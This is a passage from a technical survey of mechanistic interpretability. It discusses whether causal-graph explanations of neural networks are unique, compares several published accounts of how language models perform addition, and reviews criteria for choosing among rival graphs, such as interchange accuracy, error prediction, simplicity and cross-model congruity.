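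Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove which relabellings avoid this disagreement. They assume that each variable in a graph has its own block of coordinates in the network. A researcher can recode the values within a block in any invertible way, and can rearrange the coordinates if they keep track of which variable each one belongs to. These are the only relabellings that preserve every graph built on those blocks.

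One of Zaghw and colleagues' examples has the same form as the relabelling from D to B. If we replace X₁ with the XOR of X₁ and X₂, then "set X₁ to 0" becomes "copy the second new coordinate into the first", which no longer sets anything to a constant. By this standard, a graph whose variable means "the pair matches" and one whose variable means "the pair differs" are the same explanation, because swapping 0 and 1 affects only one block. The graphs with B and D are different explanations, because computing B₂ requires both D₁ and D₂. Zaghw and colleagues also show that a relabelling that mixes blocks sometimes leaves a particular graph intact, so the theorem isn't enough to decide every comparison.

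### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the lack of a unique explanation is a problem. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network, and several explanations may do that equally well. Others may want understanding. People tend to look for a single coherent account, and several incompatible ones can leave them feeling that they still don't know how the network works. Some philosophers of science defend multiple explanations of one thing, but mainly because the explanations address different questions or simplify in different ways. That defence doesn't cover the XOR results, where Méloux and colleagues kept the question and the type of simplification fixed.

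They point out that physics also has rival accounts with identical predictions, namely the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian formulation uses position x and velocity v, and starts from kinetic energy minus potential energy, ½mv² − ½kx². The Hamiltonian formulation uses position and momentum, p = mv, and starts from the sum of the two energies, p²/2m + ½kx². Both imply that the mass accelerates at −kx/m, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

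The comparison fits the graphs with B and D well, since a translation connects them and they agree about every fully specified experiment. It doesn't fit the two readings of the XOR circuit, which predict different outputs when someone overwrites F. Anyone planning to edit that network would need to know which reading was wrong. Even a purely pragmatic standard can therefore reject some rival graphs when applied to the right experiments.

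A pragmatic standard may also favour one of two graphs that agree on every current experiment. In the example from Geiger, Harding and Icard, a child moves from faces to arrows. If a system has a separate part for comparing the second pair, it only has to learn how to tell whether two arrows match, and the rest can stay the same. In the circuit with D₁ and D₂, the rule that uses the second pair takes all four objects at once, so there is less reason to expect the new skill to carry over.

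### Conditions for a unique graph

Statisticians usually make a model identifiable by adding assumptions about the system that produced the data. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) does the same for graphs that a program learns from a network's activations without a researcher first proposing a hypothesis. The paper assumes that neurons influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors, which become the variables of the graph. Each factor must also be anchored by at least one neuron that feeds into it and no other factor, and at least one that depends on it and no other factor.

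Suppose neuron a influences d and f, neuron b influences e and f, and neuron c influences all three. The anchor condition then requires two factors. One takes input from a and c and drives d and f, while the other takes input from b and c and drives e and f. The input anchors are a and b, and the output anchors are d and e. Saulus and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the connections between neurons uniquely determine the factors, apart from their order. Without such a condition, someone could split one factor into two without changing anything observable.

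The theorem determines the graph's arrows but not the values of its factors, because any invertible recoding of a factor leaves the neurons' behaviour unchanged. If every factor is a weighted sum of neurons plus a constant, the only possible recodings are changes of scale and starting point, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Two learned graphs could then differ in their units but not in what their variables measure.

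In simulations where the true factors were known, the learning method recovered them only approximately, even when theory implied a unique answer up to scale and starting point. Across 13 such set-ups, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. For comparison, random mixtures of the true factors in six set-ups had correlations between 0.64 and 0.70.

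The guarantee also depends on whether real networks have anchors. Saulus and colleagues expect some neurons in a large network to contribute to only one concept. Polysemantic neurons make this less certain in language models, but each factor needs only one anchor on each side, and the other neurons can contribute to any number of factors.

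## Addition in language models, explained in several ways

Between 2024 and 2026, four research groups published detailed accounts of how a language model completes a prompt such as "36+59=". They used different network parts as nodes and proposed different graphs. Several groups studied the same or closely related models, so addition is a good test of whether such explanations really conflict.

### A collection of partial rules

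Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used single MLP neurons as nodes. They studied the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They swapped the outputs of individual attention heads and MLPs and found that in Llama3-8B a few heads carry the numbers and the operator to the final token, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these MLPs, roughly 1.5%, are enough for any one operation.

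Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 36 + 59, suppose that one neuron adds a point to every answer from 90 to 99, another to every odd answer, and a third to every multiple of five. Then 95 gets three points and no other number gets more than two. The proposed graph therefore has arrows from the two numbers in the problem to many separate rules, and from each rule to the answer.

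To label the neurons, a program compared the problems that activate each neuron most with the problems a rule should cover, and accepted the label if the overlap exceeded 60%. It found a label for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. When the researchers set all the neurons for one type of rule to zero, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and usually fell less on other problems. The graph predicts a partial drop because, in the example, 95 is still tied with 91, 93, 97 and 99 after we remove the rule for multiples of five. Removing neurons for several of a problem's rules at once lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

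The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, but this measure is lenient. It is based on the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any token. If the right answer scores 19 and a wrong one scores 20, the ratio is 0.95, even though the model gets the problem wrong.

The rules also don't fully explain the model's mistakes. On average, Llama3-8B had more matching neurons on problems it got wrong than on problems it got right, though on the problems it got wrong, those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. A neuron that responds when the result is between 90 and 99 also needs information about the sum, so earlier computation must already have begun to combine the two numbers.

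### Rotation around circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J most closely, and also Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, the vector for a number a between 0 and 99 is approximately

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Kantamneni and Tegmark fit the matrix C by linear regression. The first entry places the number on a line, and each pair of waves places it on a circle that it goes round once for every increase of T. The whole shape has nine coordinates, and they call it a generalised helix because a line combined with one circle makes a helix.

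In their graph, the helices for a and b determine a helix for a + b, which determines the answer. They propose that the model adds by rotation, as on a clock face, summing the angles of the two numbers on every circle. The table shows this for 36 + 59, leaving out full turns.

| Steps per turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What the angle implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
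| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The largest circle alone would be enough if the model could read it perfectly. But 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle of ten, so the smaller circles make the answer less sensitive to noise.

To test the representation, the researchers ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, such as 12 + 59, and replaced that number's vector with the fitted helix for 36. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer to the new sum (95 in this example) by 7.21 on average. Copying the real vector for 36 raised it by 8.34, and keeping only the nine directions along which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13. Unlike DAS, the regression never used the model's outputs, so it couldn't have shaped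 the helix to produce this effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into the answer. 1% of the neurons (4,587) were enough to solve 80% of the problems. The researchers also replaced the input to each of these neurons with a formula made of linear terms and waves with the same four periods, which gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

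What they couldn't find was the rotation itself. They suspect that the model uses an identity from trigonometry,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For the circle of ten, this gives (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) = −1, which is the cosine of 180°. But small transformers trained on modular addition can also use another method, the Pizza algorithm, to get from the inputs' circles to the sum's circle. The experiments therefore support the three helices better than they support any particular way of combining them. The helix is also an incomplete description of how GPT-J represents numbers. On multiplication by 1.5, the helix scored 5.16, below the 6.65 for the nine directions of greatest variation.

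### A rough total and a last digit

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older models. The nodes in their graph are features of a cross-layer transcoder, each of which can add to the output of the current MLP and every later one. The graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" is as follows.

1. Some features represent the rough size of each number, and others represent its last digit.
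2. "Lookup table" features respond to combinations, such as one number that ends in 6 and another that ends in 9.
3. The rough sizes lead to a feature for totals near 92, while the last digits lead to a feature for totals that end in 5.
4. Together these activate a feature for totals that end in 95, and the model outputs 95.

The second step is necessary because a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The problems 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same first numbers and the same second numbers, so the feature's inputs for these two problems have the same combined total as for the first two. At least one of them must then activate the feature too, even though neither adds up to 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't get its information directly from the two numbers.

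The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of a group of features. Reversing the features for a first number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the rough-size route mostly intact, and the model output 98. Reversing the features for 9 gave 91. Reversing the rough-size features disrupted the rough total but left the last digit unchanged.

The two answers, 98 and 91, don't rule out the school method of adding the last digits and carrying a one. They could come from 9 + 9 and 6 + 5 in the last column, both of which carry a one and leave a 9 in the tens place. The better evidence for separate routes is that the rough-size features barely changed. The graph also doesn't predict the new last digits. Adding 9 to itself would explain 98, but adding 6 to itself in the other test would give 92 instead of 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these digits.

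The transcoder imitates Haiku's MLPs with a normalised error of 21.7%, so its features leave out some of the computation. The graph also treats attention as fixed, so it can't explain why the model moves information from one token to another.

### Months in base ten

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as points around a circle, where it could move six steps from August to reach February.

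Swaps can distinguish the two graphs. One month after February and seven months after August are both March, but the sums are 2 + 1 = 3 and 8 + 7 = 15. If the model moved directly round the circle of months, its internal result would be the same for both questions. The researchers used subspaces that DAS had found to copy the result into plain addition prompts. Results copied from questions with the same answer month but different sums always made the model output different numbers.

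They located the addition by running DAS at every layer for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either input worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer began to work. Weekdays, hours and ordinary sums showed a similar pattern.

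Swaps between tasks are stronger evidence, because DAS had trained on each task separately. After a swap from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model should answer February. Swaps from addition gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they were about as accurate as the model's normal answers. Swaps from months questions into addition gave the predicted number over 60% of the time, including some outputs that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The model had often found the right sum even when it named the wrong month.

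Feucht and colleagues traced the addition in layer 18 to 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the contributions within each group add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on a circle with that group's period. For 36 + 59, the arrows should point to 1, 0, 5, 15, 45 and 95. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas setting all the others in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. Removing the two neurons with a period of 2 made neighbouring answers more likely, which for this sum would be 94 and 96.

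These neurons may supply part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find. The identity for cos(x + y) requires products, and each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of its input. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading from the starting point and the other from the amount to add. But in ordinary sums, all 28 mix both numbers in both readings. Swapping one of the numbers at this stage also worked only about 60% of the time, which suggests that the model had already begun to combine them.

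The account doesn't explain how Llama converts 14 into February. The researchers could change the answer by moving the state along the circles only when they also made the signal ten times its normal size, so other information probably contributes to the result.

### Where the predictions differ

Some of these accounts describe the same thing in different words. A neuron that favours odd answers is one of the partial rules in the first account and part of the circle of two in the second and fourth. Under either description, removing it should make 94 and 96 more likely. Ameisen and colleagues also regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the calculation on circles, and say their results broadly agree with the collection of rules.

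But the two accounts lead to different predictions when the encoded sum is changed. In a graph of independent rules, every rule gets its information from 36 and 59. Suppose an experimenter runs Llama through layer 18 and then changes the encoded sum from 95 to 61. If the later neurons still depend on the two original numbers, they should keep promoting 95. If they depend on the encoded sum, the model should output 61. The DAS results support the second prediction, because after layer 18 swapping the sum works and swapping the inputs mostly fails. Independent rules are therefore an incomplete account of Llama, although Nikankin and colleagues' neurons may well turn the sum into an answer.

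Changing only the last digit of 36 to 0 would test for carrying. In the school method, 0 + 9 leaves nothing to carry, so the answer becomes 89. In the helix account, an experimenter could make this change by replacing the first number's positions on the circles of 2, 5 and 10 with those for 30. The line and the circle of 100 would still indicate 95, but the smaller circles would indicate a last digit of 9, and the closest such number to 95 is 99. The graph for Haiku gives no firm prediction, because its rough total is near 92 and it doesn't show how strongly this favours 99 over 89.

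The accounts also differ over ranges. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 should be inactive when the result is 60. But 60 and 160 are the same point on the circle of 100, so a neuron that depended only on this circle would respond equally to both. The answers that were 100 too high in Llama fit the circle, since the swap apparently transferred the last two digits without the hundreds. But Haiku has features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which waves don't describe. A model could use both kinds of information.

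### Why the accounts differ

The table shows which models and numbers each group used.

| Account | Models | Nodes | Numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and 70B | Neurons | Up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Helix subspaces, then heads, MLPs and neurons | 0 to 99 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model | Transcoder features | 0 to 99 |
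| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Subspaces and neurons | 1 to 100, with months, weekdays and hours |

The rules and the helix have been studied in the same versions of GPT-J and Pythia. The formulas for GPT-J's neurons come closest to a direct comparison, and their 75% result suggests that linear and periodic functions can describe most of what these neurons do. Much of the difference between the two explanations comes from the choice of mediator, because one group started with individual neurons and the other with the vectors that neurons take as input.

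The helix and the 28 neurons were both found in Llama-3.1-8B, where Feucht and colleagues also found circles with base-ten periods. But the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in this model than in the other two. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this to the multiplication in its MLPs. The models may therefore combine similar representations of numbers in different ways. The rules and the 28 neurons were found in neighbouring versions of Llama. It would be informative to check how many of the 28 are among the 200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues' method ranks as most important in the same layer.

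None of the other three accounts is about Haiku. Its weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't look for the helix or the 28 neurons in it. Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with the earlier findings, but similar features in different models can't establish that the models use the same mechanism.

Prompt format seems to matter less. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared equations, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models, and found a core of important neurons shared by all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. However, the neurons were in later layers, and they copied the activations at the final token, where a probe can already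 read the answer. The copying may therefore have only transferred a finished answer, as in the trivial model of addition.

Training and the format of the numbers may matter more. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on multiplication that does store a carry explicitly. A space before each digit of the answer gives the model a position to store it. According to the paper, this is consistent with the findings of partial rules in large models, because their training data never forced them to learn systematic carrying. Llama 3 also reads each number up to 999 as a single token, whereas the school method needs separate digits.

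The evidence on whether large models handle each digit separately is mixed. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of the answer in a range of models, and finds that changing a group selectively changes its digit. These groups can't all work from their own columns alone. In 36 + 59, the tens digit is 9 instead of 8 only because 6 + 9 exceeds 9, so the tens group needs either a carry or a good estimate of the total.

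In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes that detect carries almost perfectly by layer 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But other probes could decode the sum by the same layer, so the model may not use the detectable carry to add. That would fit the earlier finding that Llama-3.1-8B still adds almost perfectly after researchers remove a supposed carry variable.

One model may also use more than one method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses DAS to compare partial rules with an exact rule for judging which of two quantities is larger. It concludes that both kinds of rule could coexist, and that its tests can't identify a single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark also say that rotation may be one of several methods the model uses to add. But in GPT-J, removing the helix from a number's vector did about as much damage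 as removing the entire vector, so any other method the model uses must depend heavily on the same nine dimensions.

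## Grounds for preferring one graph

When a model uses more than one method, every proposed graph can score poorly. Suppose a network adds three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, and one place inside it stores X + Y when X is 5 or less and Y + Z otherwise. The graph that adds X and Y first is correct for about half the inputs, but it predicts the output of only about 32% of swaps, because a swap usually fails unless the base and the source both come from that half. The graph that adds Y and Z first also scores 32%, even though the two graphs together describe this part of the network completely.

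### Letting different inputs follow different graphs

Pîslar and colleagues found a less clear-cut version of this problem after fine-tuning GPT-2 small to add three numbers perfectly. They used DAS to search for each graph's variable P in a 256-dimensional subspace of the residual stream after every layer. Up to layer 4, they could find X, Y and Z separately with high accuracy. By layer 11, only the trivial model, which scored 100% at every layer, still fitted. In between, the scores changed gradually, and the graphs for X + Y and for Z did best, though neither was fully accurate. X + Y probably beats the other partial sums because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right, so at Y it can use X but not Z. These scores don't show exactly where the addition happens, because a subspace that holds X and Y separately would also pass the test for X + Y.

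An intermediate score is hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the graph might be right for most inputs or misleading for all of them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore build a combined causal model, which divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own graph. For example, it might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and add everything at once for larger X. For each input, the model leaves the variables from the unused graphs empty.

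To find the groups, they first test each graph on every pair of the 1,000 inputs, swapping in both directions. They then proceed as follows:

1. Choose the lowest IIA they will accept, such as 95%.
2. For each graph, rank the inputs by how many successful swaps they take part in, and add them to a group in that order for as long as the group's IIA stays high enough.
3. Keep the largest group and its graph, and repeat with the remaining inputs.
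4. Assign any inputs that are left over to the trivial model.

The combined model's strength is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial graph. Strength is zero when every input is assigned to the trivial model, which is perfectly faithful. Assigning every input to one non-trivial graph raises strength to 100%, but makes faithfulness equal to that graph's overall IIA. Between these extremes, a researcher can increase strength by accepting more failed swaps.

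For layer 7 of the addition model, combinations were stronger than single graphs when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%, but had no advantage at 80%. The researchers found the same pattern in a second GPT-2 model, which they had trained to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". One can evaluate this expression from the inside out, or first use De Morgan's laws to rewrite it as "X or not Y". At layer 10, one graph stored whether X has a "not" directly in front of it, and another stored the value of X after the rewriting. Each covered less than half of the 64 inputs without any failed swaps, but together they covered 88%. At a required IIA of 80%, every graph covered all the inputs, so that threshold couldn't distinguish between them.

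Part of the improvement comes from the method itself. Two graphs give more chances to fit each input than one, and the procedure scores the groups on the same swaps it used to form them. It also scores only swaps within a group, so the combined model can be perfectly faithful even if every swap between groups fails. Strength is also a crude measure, because an input counts in full even if its graph only stores a copy of X, which explains much less of the computation than a graph with a partial sum.

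### Sorting inputs by whether a graph works

A list of the inputs in each group doesn't show what they have in common or which group an untested input belongs to. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

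The first test of this method used a GPT-2 model that judges whether a statement of the form "R or S" is true. R means that two pairs of symbols both differ, and S means that a third pair matches. The starting graph deliberately contained only the final answer. DAS found an early location where this graph scored 0.78. Sorting the inputs gave one group in which R was always false and another in which it was always true.

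We'd expect this pattern if the location held only S. When R is false, S is the answer, so swapping S works. But suppose R is true and S is false in the base, and both are false in the source. The graph predicts "false", while the network still has the base's R and answers "true". With random inputs, a location that holds only S would score about 81%, close to the score DAS found. The researchers therefore added R to the graph as a separate variable. When they repeated the procedure on R, they found one of the two comparisons R depends on. They had used an imperfect score to find a better graph, which neither DAS nor IIA can do alone.

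The method also worked on a pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The prompts listed ten people and what each was doing, such as filling a cup with beer, and then asked about one of them. According to the proposed graph, the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The group where the graph worked consisted mostly of questions about the first three people or the last one. Other researchers had already found by hand that the graph fails in the middle of the list, but this method found the boundary from the swap results. IIA within the group was 90% when a classifier chose the group using only position, and 98% when a classifier used SAE features, though the second classifier's rule is harder to read.

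In another experiment, sorting produced a misleadingly high score. Li and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that stores the language spoken in a city separately from other facts, such as its country. The IIA was 14.3% overall, but sorting produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Swapping the language between Madrid and Lima should leave the answer as Spanish, so a swap that has no effect still counts as a success. Li and colleagues rightly treat the result as a failure of the subspace. The group in which R is always true has the same defect, because the answer there is always "true". A fair score for a group would count only swaps that should change the output according to the graph.

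### Predicting which answers will be right

A graph that describes how a model gets its answers right should also help to identify the answers the model gets wrong. This would be most useful on unfamiliar inputs, where a graph that fits only the tested cases would fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), judging whether a price lies between two limits, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. For each task, they took a graph from earlier research and used DAS to find its variables on ordinary prompts.

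Their most successful method is counterfactual simulation. The model answers a new question, and the experimenter saves the value in the variable's subspace and copies it into runs on several other questions that the model is known to answer correctly. If the outputs change as the graph predicts, the model has probably computed the variable correctly, and its answer to the new question is more likely to be right.

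For example, the new question might be an IOI sentence with Chinese names in which the giver is named first. The experimenter copies the position signal from that sentence into the run on "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The graph now predicts "Kristi" instead of "Juana". If many such swaps don't produce the predicted name, the model may not have computed the position properly in the sentences with Chinese names.

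The researchers compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes they trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The confidence column shows the best of four confidence measures, and the probe reads the last token of the prompt.

| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
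|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI with Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| City questions in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Exam questions with a distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter request reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation ranked first in eight of the ten altered settings, but it had no general advantage on ordinary prompts. There, the probe was better at judging prices (0.96 against 0.91), and confidence was slightly better on exam questions. Testing whether the variable still played the same causal role helped most. Knowing its location was not enough, since a probe that read the same causal variables scored only 0.81 on Chinese names and 0.69 on the new currency.

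Even an incomplete graph was useful. The graph for the exam questions described only how the model selects an option by its position, with nothing about law or algebra. The gain over confidence was small, though, and clearest on tasks with a well-understood algorithm.

This test is weaker than predicting behaviour in advance, because the model has to process the new question before anyone can extract the variable. The test could also miss a consistent mistake. In some versions, the experimenter infers the variable's expected value from the model's answer, so if the model computed the wrong position and then based its answer on it, the swaps would succeed and the wrong answer would look reliable.

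Huang and colleagues compared different subspaces for the same variable, not rival graphs. Subspaces with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, until IIA approached 100%. Some early-layer subspaces had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. When two subspaces have similar IIA, the researchers suggest choosing the one that predicts correctness better. Graphs could be compared the same way, and a graph would be less likely to pass this test by accident than to pass another round of swaps on familiar prompts. Results so far show that good graphs can predict errors, but not whether wrong graphs would predict them less well.

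### Counting parts

If several graphs pass these tests, simplicity is a natural way to choose among them. A simpler graph makes fewer claims that could be wrong and gives a researcher less freedom to fit chance patterns in the tested inputs. But simplicity can be measured by counting different things.

The easiest way to measure a graph's simplicity is to count its variables. By this count, a graph that adds three numbers in one step is simpler than one that stores X + Y first. But if only additions of two numbers count as basic steps, the one-step graph also needs two additions, so it is no simpler. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva describe the general trade-off that a graph with fewer variables needs a more complicated rule for each one.

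One can also compare explanations by how many parts of the network they use. Mueller and colleagues point out that some researchers leave out only redundant parts, while others look for the smallest set that reaches high faithfulness. In the adder with duplicate units A and B, the smallest set can leave out B, although an explanation without B gets some swaps wrong.

Description length, the number of bits needed to write down the graph, its rules and any exceptions, is a more general measure. It captures complexity in combined models that their strength doesn't measure. In the logic task, a plain list that assigns each of the 64 inputs to one of two graphs or to the trivial model takes about 101 bits, while a complete table of the correct answers takes only 64. The combined model is still more informative than the table because it predicts the results of swaps, but it is hardly a simple explanation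 unless a short rule can replace the list. Description length also depends on the language in which we write the graph. For example, XOR is shorter in a language with a symbol for "exactly one is true".

The alignment map also has to be described, so a small graph that requires a complex non-linear map may take longer to describe overall than a larger graph whose variables are single neurons. Researchers have no agreed way to weigh an extra node in the graph against extra complexity in the map, and changing the weighting can reverse a close ranking.

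Measurement error is another reason to ignore small differences. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, the measured effect of a single component varies widely from input to input, and methods that search for circuits amplify this variation. Repeating the search on a new sample of sentences might easily add or remove a few components, so it would be unwise to prefer a circuit of 26 heads to one of 28 just because it is smaller.

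There is also little reason to expect a network to use the simplest graph. Training rewards correct outputs and barely penalizes duplicate or backup components when the network has spare capacity. For IOI, the circuit without backup heads was simpler and came closer to the full model's score, but it was incomplete. Simplicity is a more useful criterion when the graphs differ greatly in complexity. If one graph needs a separate rule for each of a thousand inputs and another needs a single formula, the longer one may only be a list of the test results.

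### Finding the same graph in other networks

A graph that researchers find in many independently trained networks is less likely to be an accident of one network or one search. But to compare graphs across networks, researchers normally have to work out a graph for each network first, and each network may have several competing graphs. Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without writing the interpretation down.

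Under one definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so the test uses a sample. For each of the two networks being compared, the experimenter makes variants by changing components that play no part in the behaviour, which should leave the interpretation intact. The experimenter then measures how well a linear map can turn one network's internal states into another's.

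If networks 1 and 2 have the same interpretation, a variant of network 1 should be no closer to network 1 than network 2 is. Each round makes one such comparison starting from network 1 and another starting from network 2. If the variant is the closer one in s comparisons over n rounds, the score, called congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give twenty comparisons. If the variant is closer in eleven of them, s/n is 1.1 and the congruity is 0.9. If it is closer in all twenty, the congruity is 0, which suggests different interpretations.

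Sun and Toneva checked the test on small transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each algorithm, with varying architectures and weights. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one. The score can therefore detect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

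Earlier work on IOI had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. In tests on models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this result holds, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply the resulting graph to Pythia-2.8B, which takes much more compute to analyze.

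However, the models with the same circuit also belong to the same family, so they have similar architectures and training data. The low score between families could reflect differences in architecture or training data instead of a difference in algorithm. The sorting and counting networks are better evidence, because networks with the same algorithm had different architectures. Comparing two language models from different families that are known to use the same algorithm would be a useful further test.

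The method also requires that someone has already found a circuit, because the experimenter must know which components don't matter before making variants of a language model. If the circuit is incomplete, the experimenter could alter something important. Linear maps may also miss a similarity between two networks that store the same variables in differently curved shapes.

Even a perfect test of equivalence between networks wouldn't identify the right graph. It would only give us reason to re-examine a graph that fits one of two equivalent networks but not the other. A graph can recur in every network and still be uninformative, like the trivial model of addition. And if one network has learned an unusual method, the correct graph for it would not appear in any other network.

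### What the explanation is for

Mueller and colleagues apply general criteria to every mediator, and they also give each of three research goals its own main test of success.

| Goal | Main test of success | Suggested starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a behaviour | People can understand the explanation, and it matches the network | Learned features, such as those of an SAE |
| Check a hypothesis | Swapping a variable changes the output as predicted | Subspaces found by DAS |
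| Locate and edit | The edit works on new inputs without side effects | Whole layers, or groups of heads or neurons |

For a model that answers multiple-choice questions, the right starting point depends on the goal. A company that wants to know when the model will fail, and has no theory about how it works, should start with features that it didn't have to specify in advance, since the cause may be something unexpected. A team that wants to correct particular wrong facts can start by testing whole layers to find where to intervene, and may never need to know how the model chooses among the options. A scientist who asks whether the model represents truthfulness as a separate concept needs pairs of inputs that differ only in truthfulness, and a method that tests for that variable, such as distributed alignment search (DAS).

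A graph that helps explain a model won't necessarily help someone edit it. According to Mueller and colleagues, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the places where causal tests locate a fact aren't always the best places to edit it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for a graph, and an editor may reasonably change a part of the network that isn't in the best causal graph. Later edits or fine-tuning can also change the network enough that researchers have to find its learned directions again, so a company that explains its model's failures and then repairs them may need a new explanation.

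Once a researcher has fixed the inputs, the swap and the predicted output, an experiment can show that a graph's prediction is wrong, whatever the researcher expected. The position graph, for example, failed for people in the middle of Gemma's list. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that researchers can judge their causal models only by whether the variables and relationships match their own expectations. This is a fair worry about labels such as "truthfulness", because somebody has to decide which inputs count as truthful.

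A graph's purpose determines how much detail it needs, which inputs it must cover and which mistakes are tolerable. The position graph is adequate for someone who asks Gemma only about the first three people in the list, but not for someone who asks about the fifth. Both people should still agree on what happens when an experimenter swaps the fifth position into a run. If two graphs predict different results for that swap, at least one is wrong, whatever their purpose.

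Purpose matters more when two graphs give the same result for every operation an experimenter could specify, as the two descriptions of the hierarchical equality circuit do. An engineer who plans to overwrite single neurons may choose the graph whose variables are those neurons, while someone who wants to compare the circuit with a person's reasoning may prefer the graph with a separate comparison for each pair.
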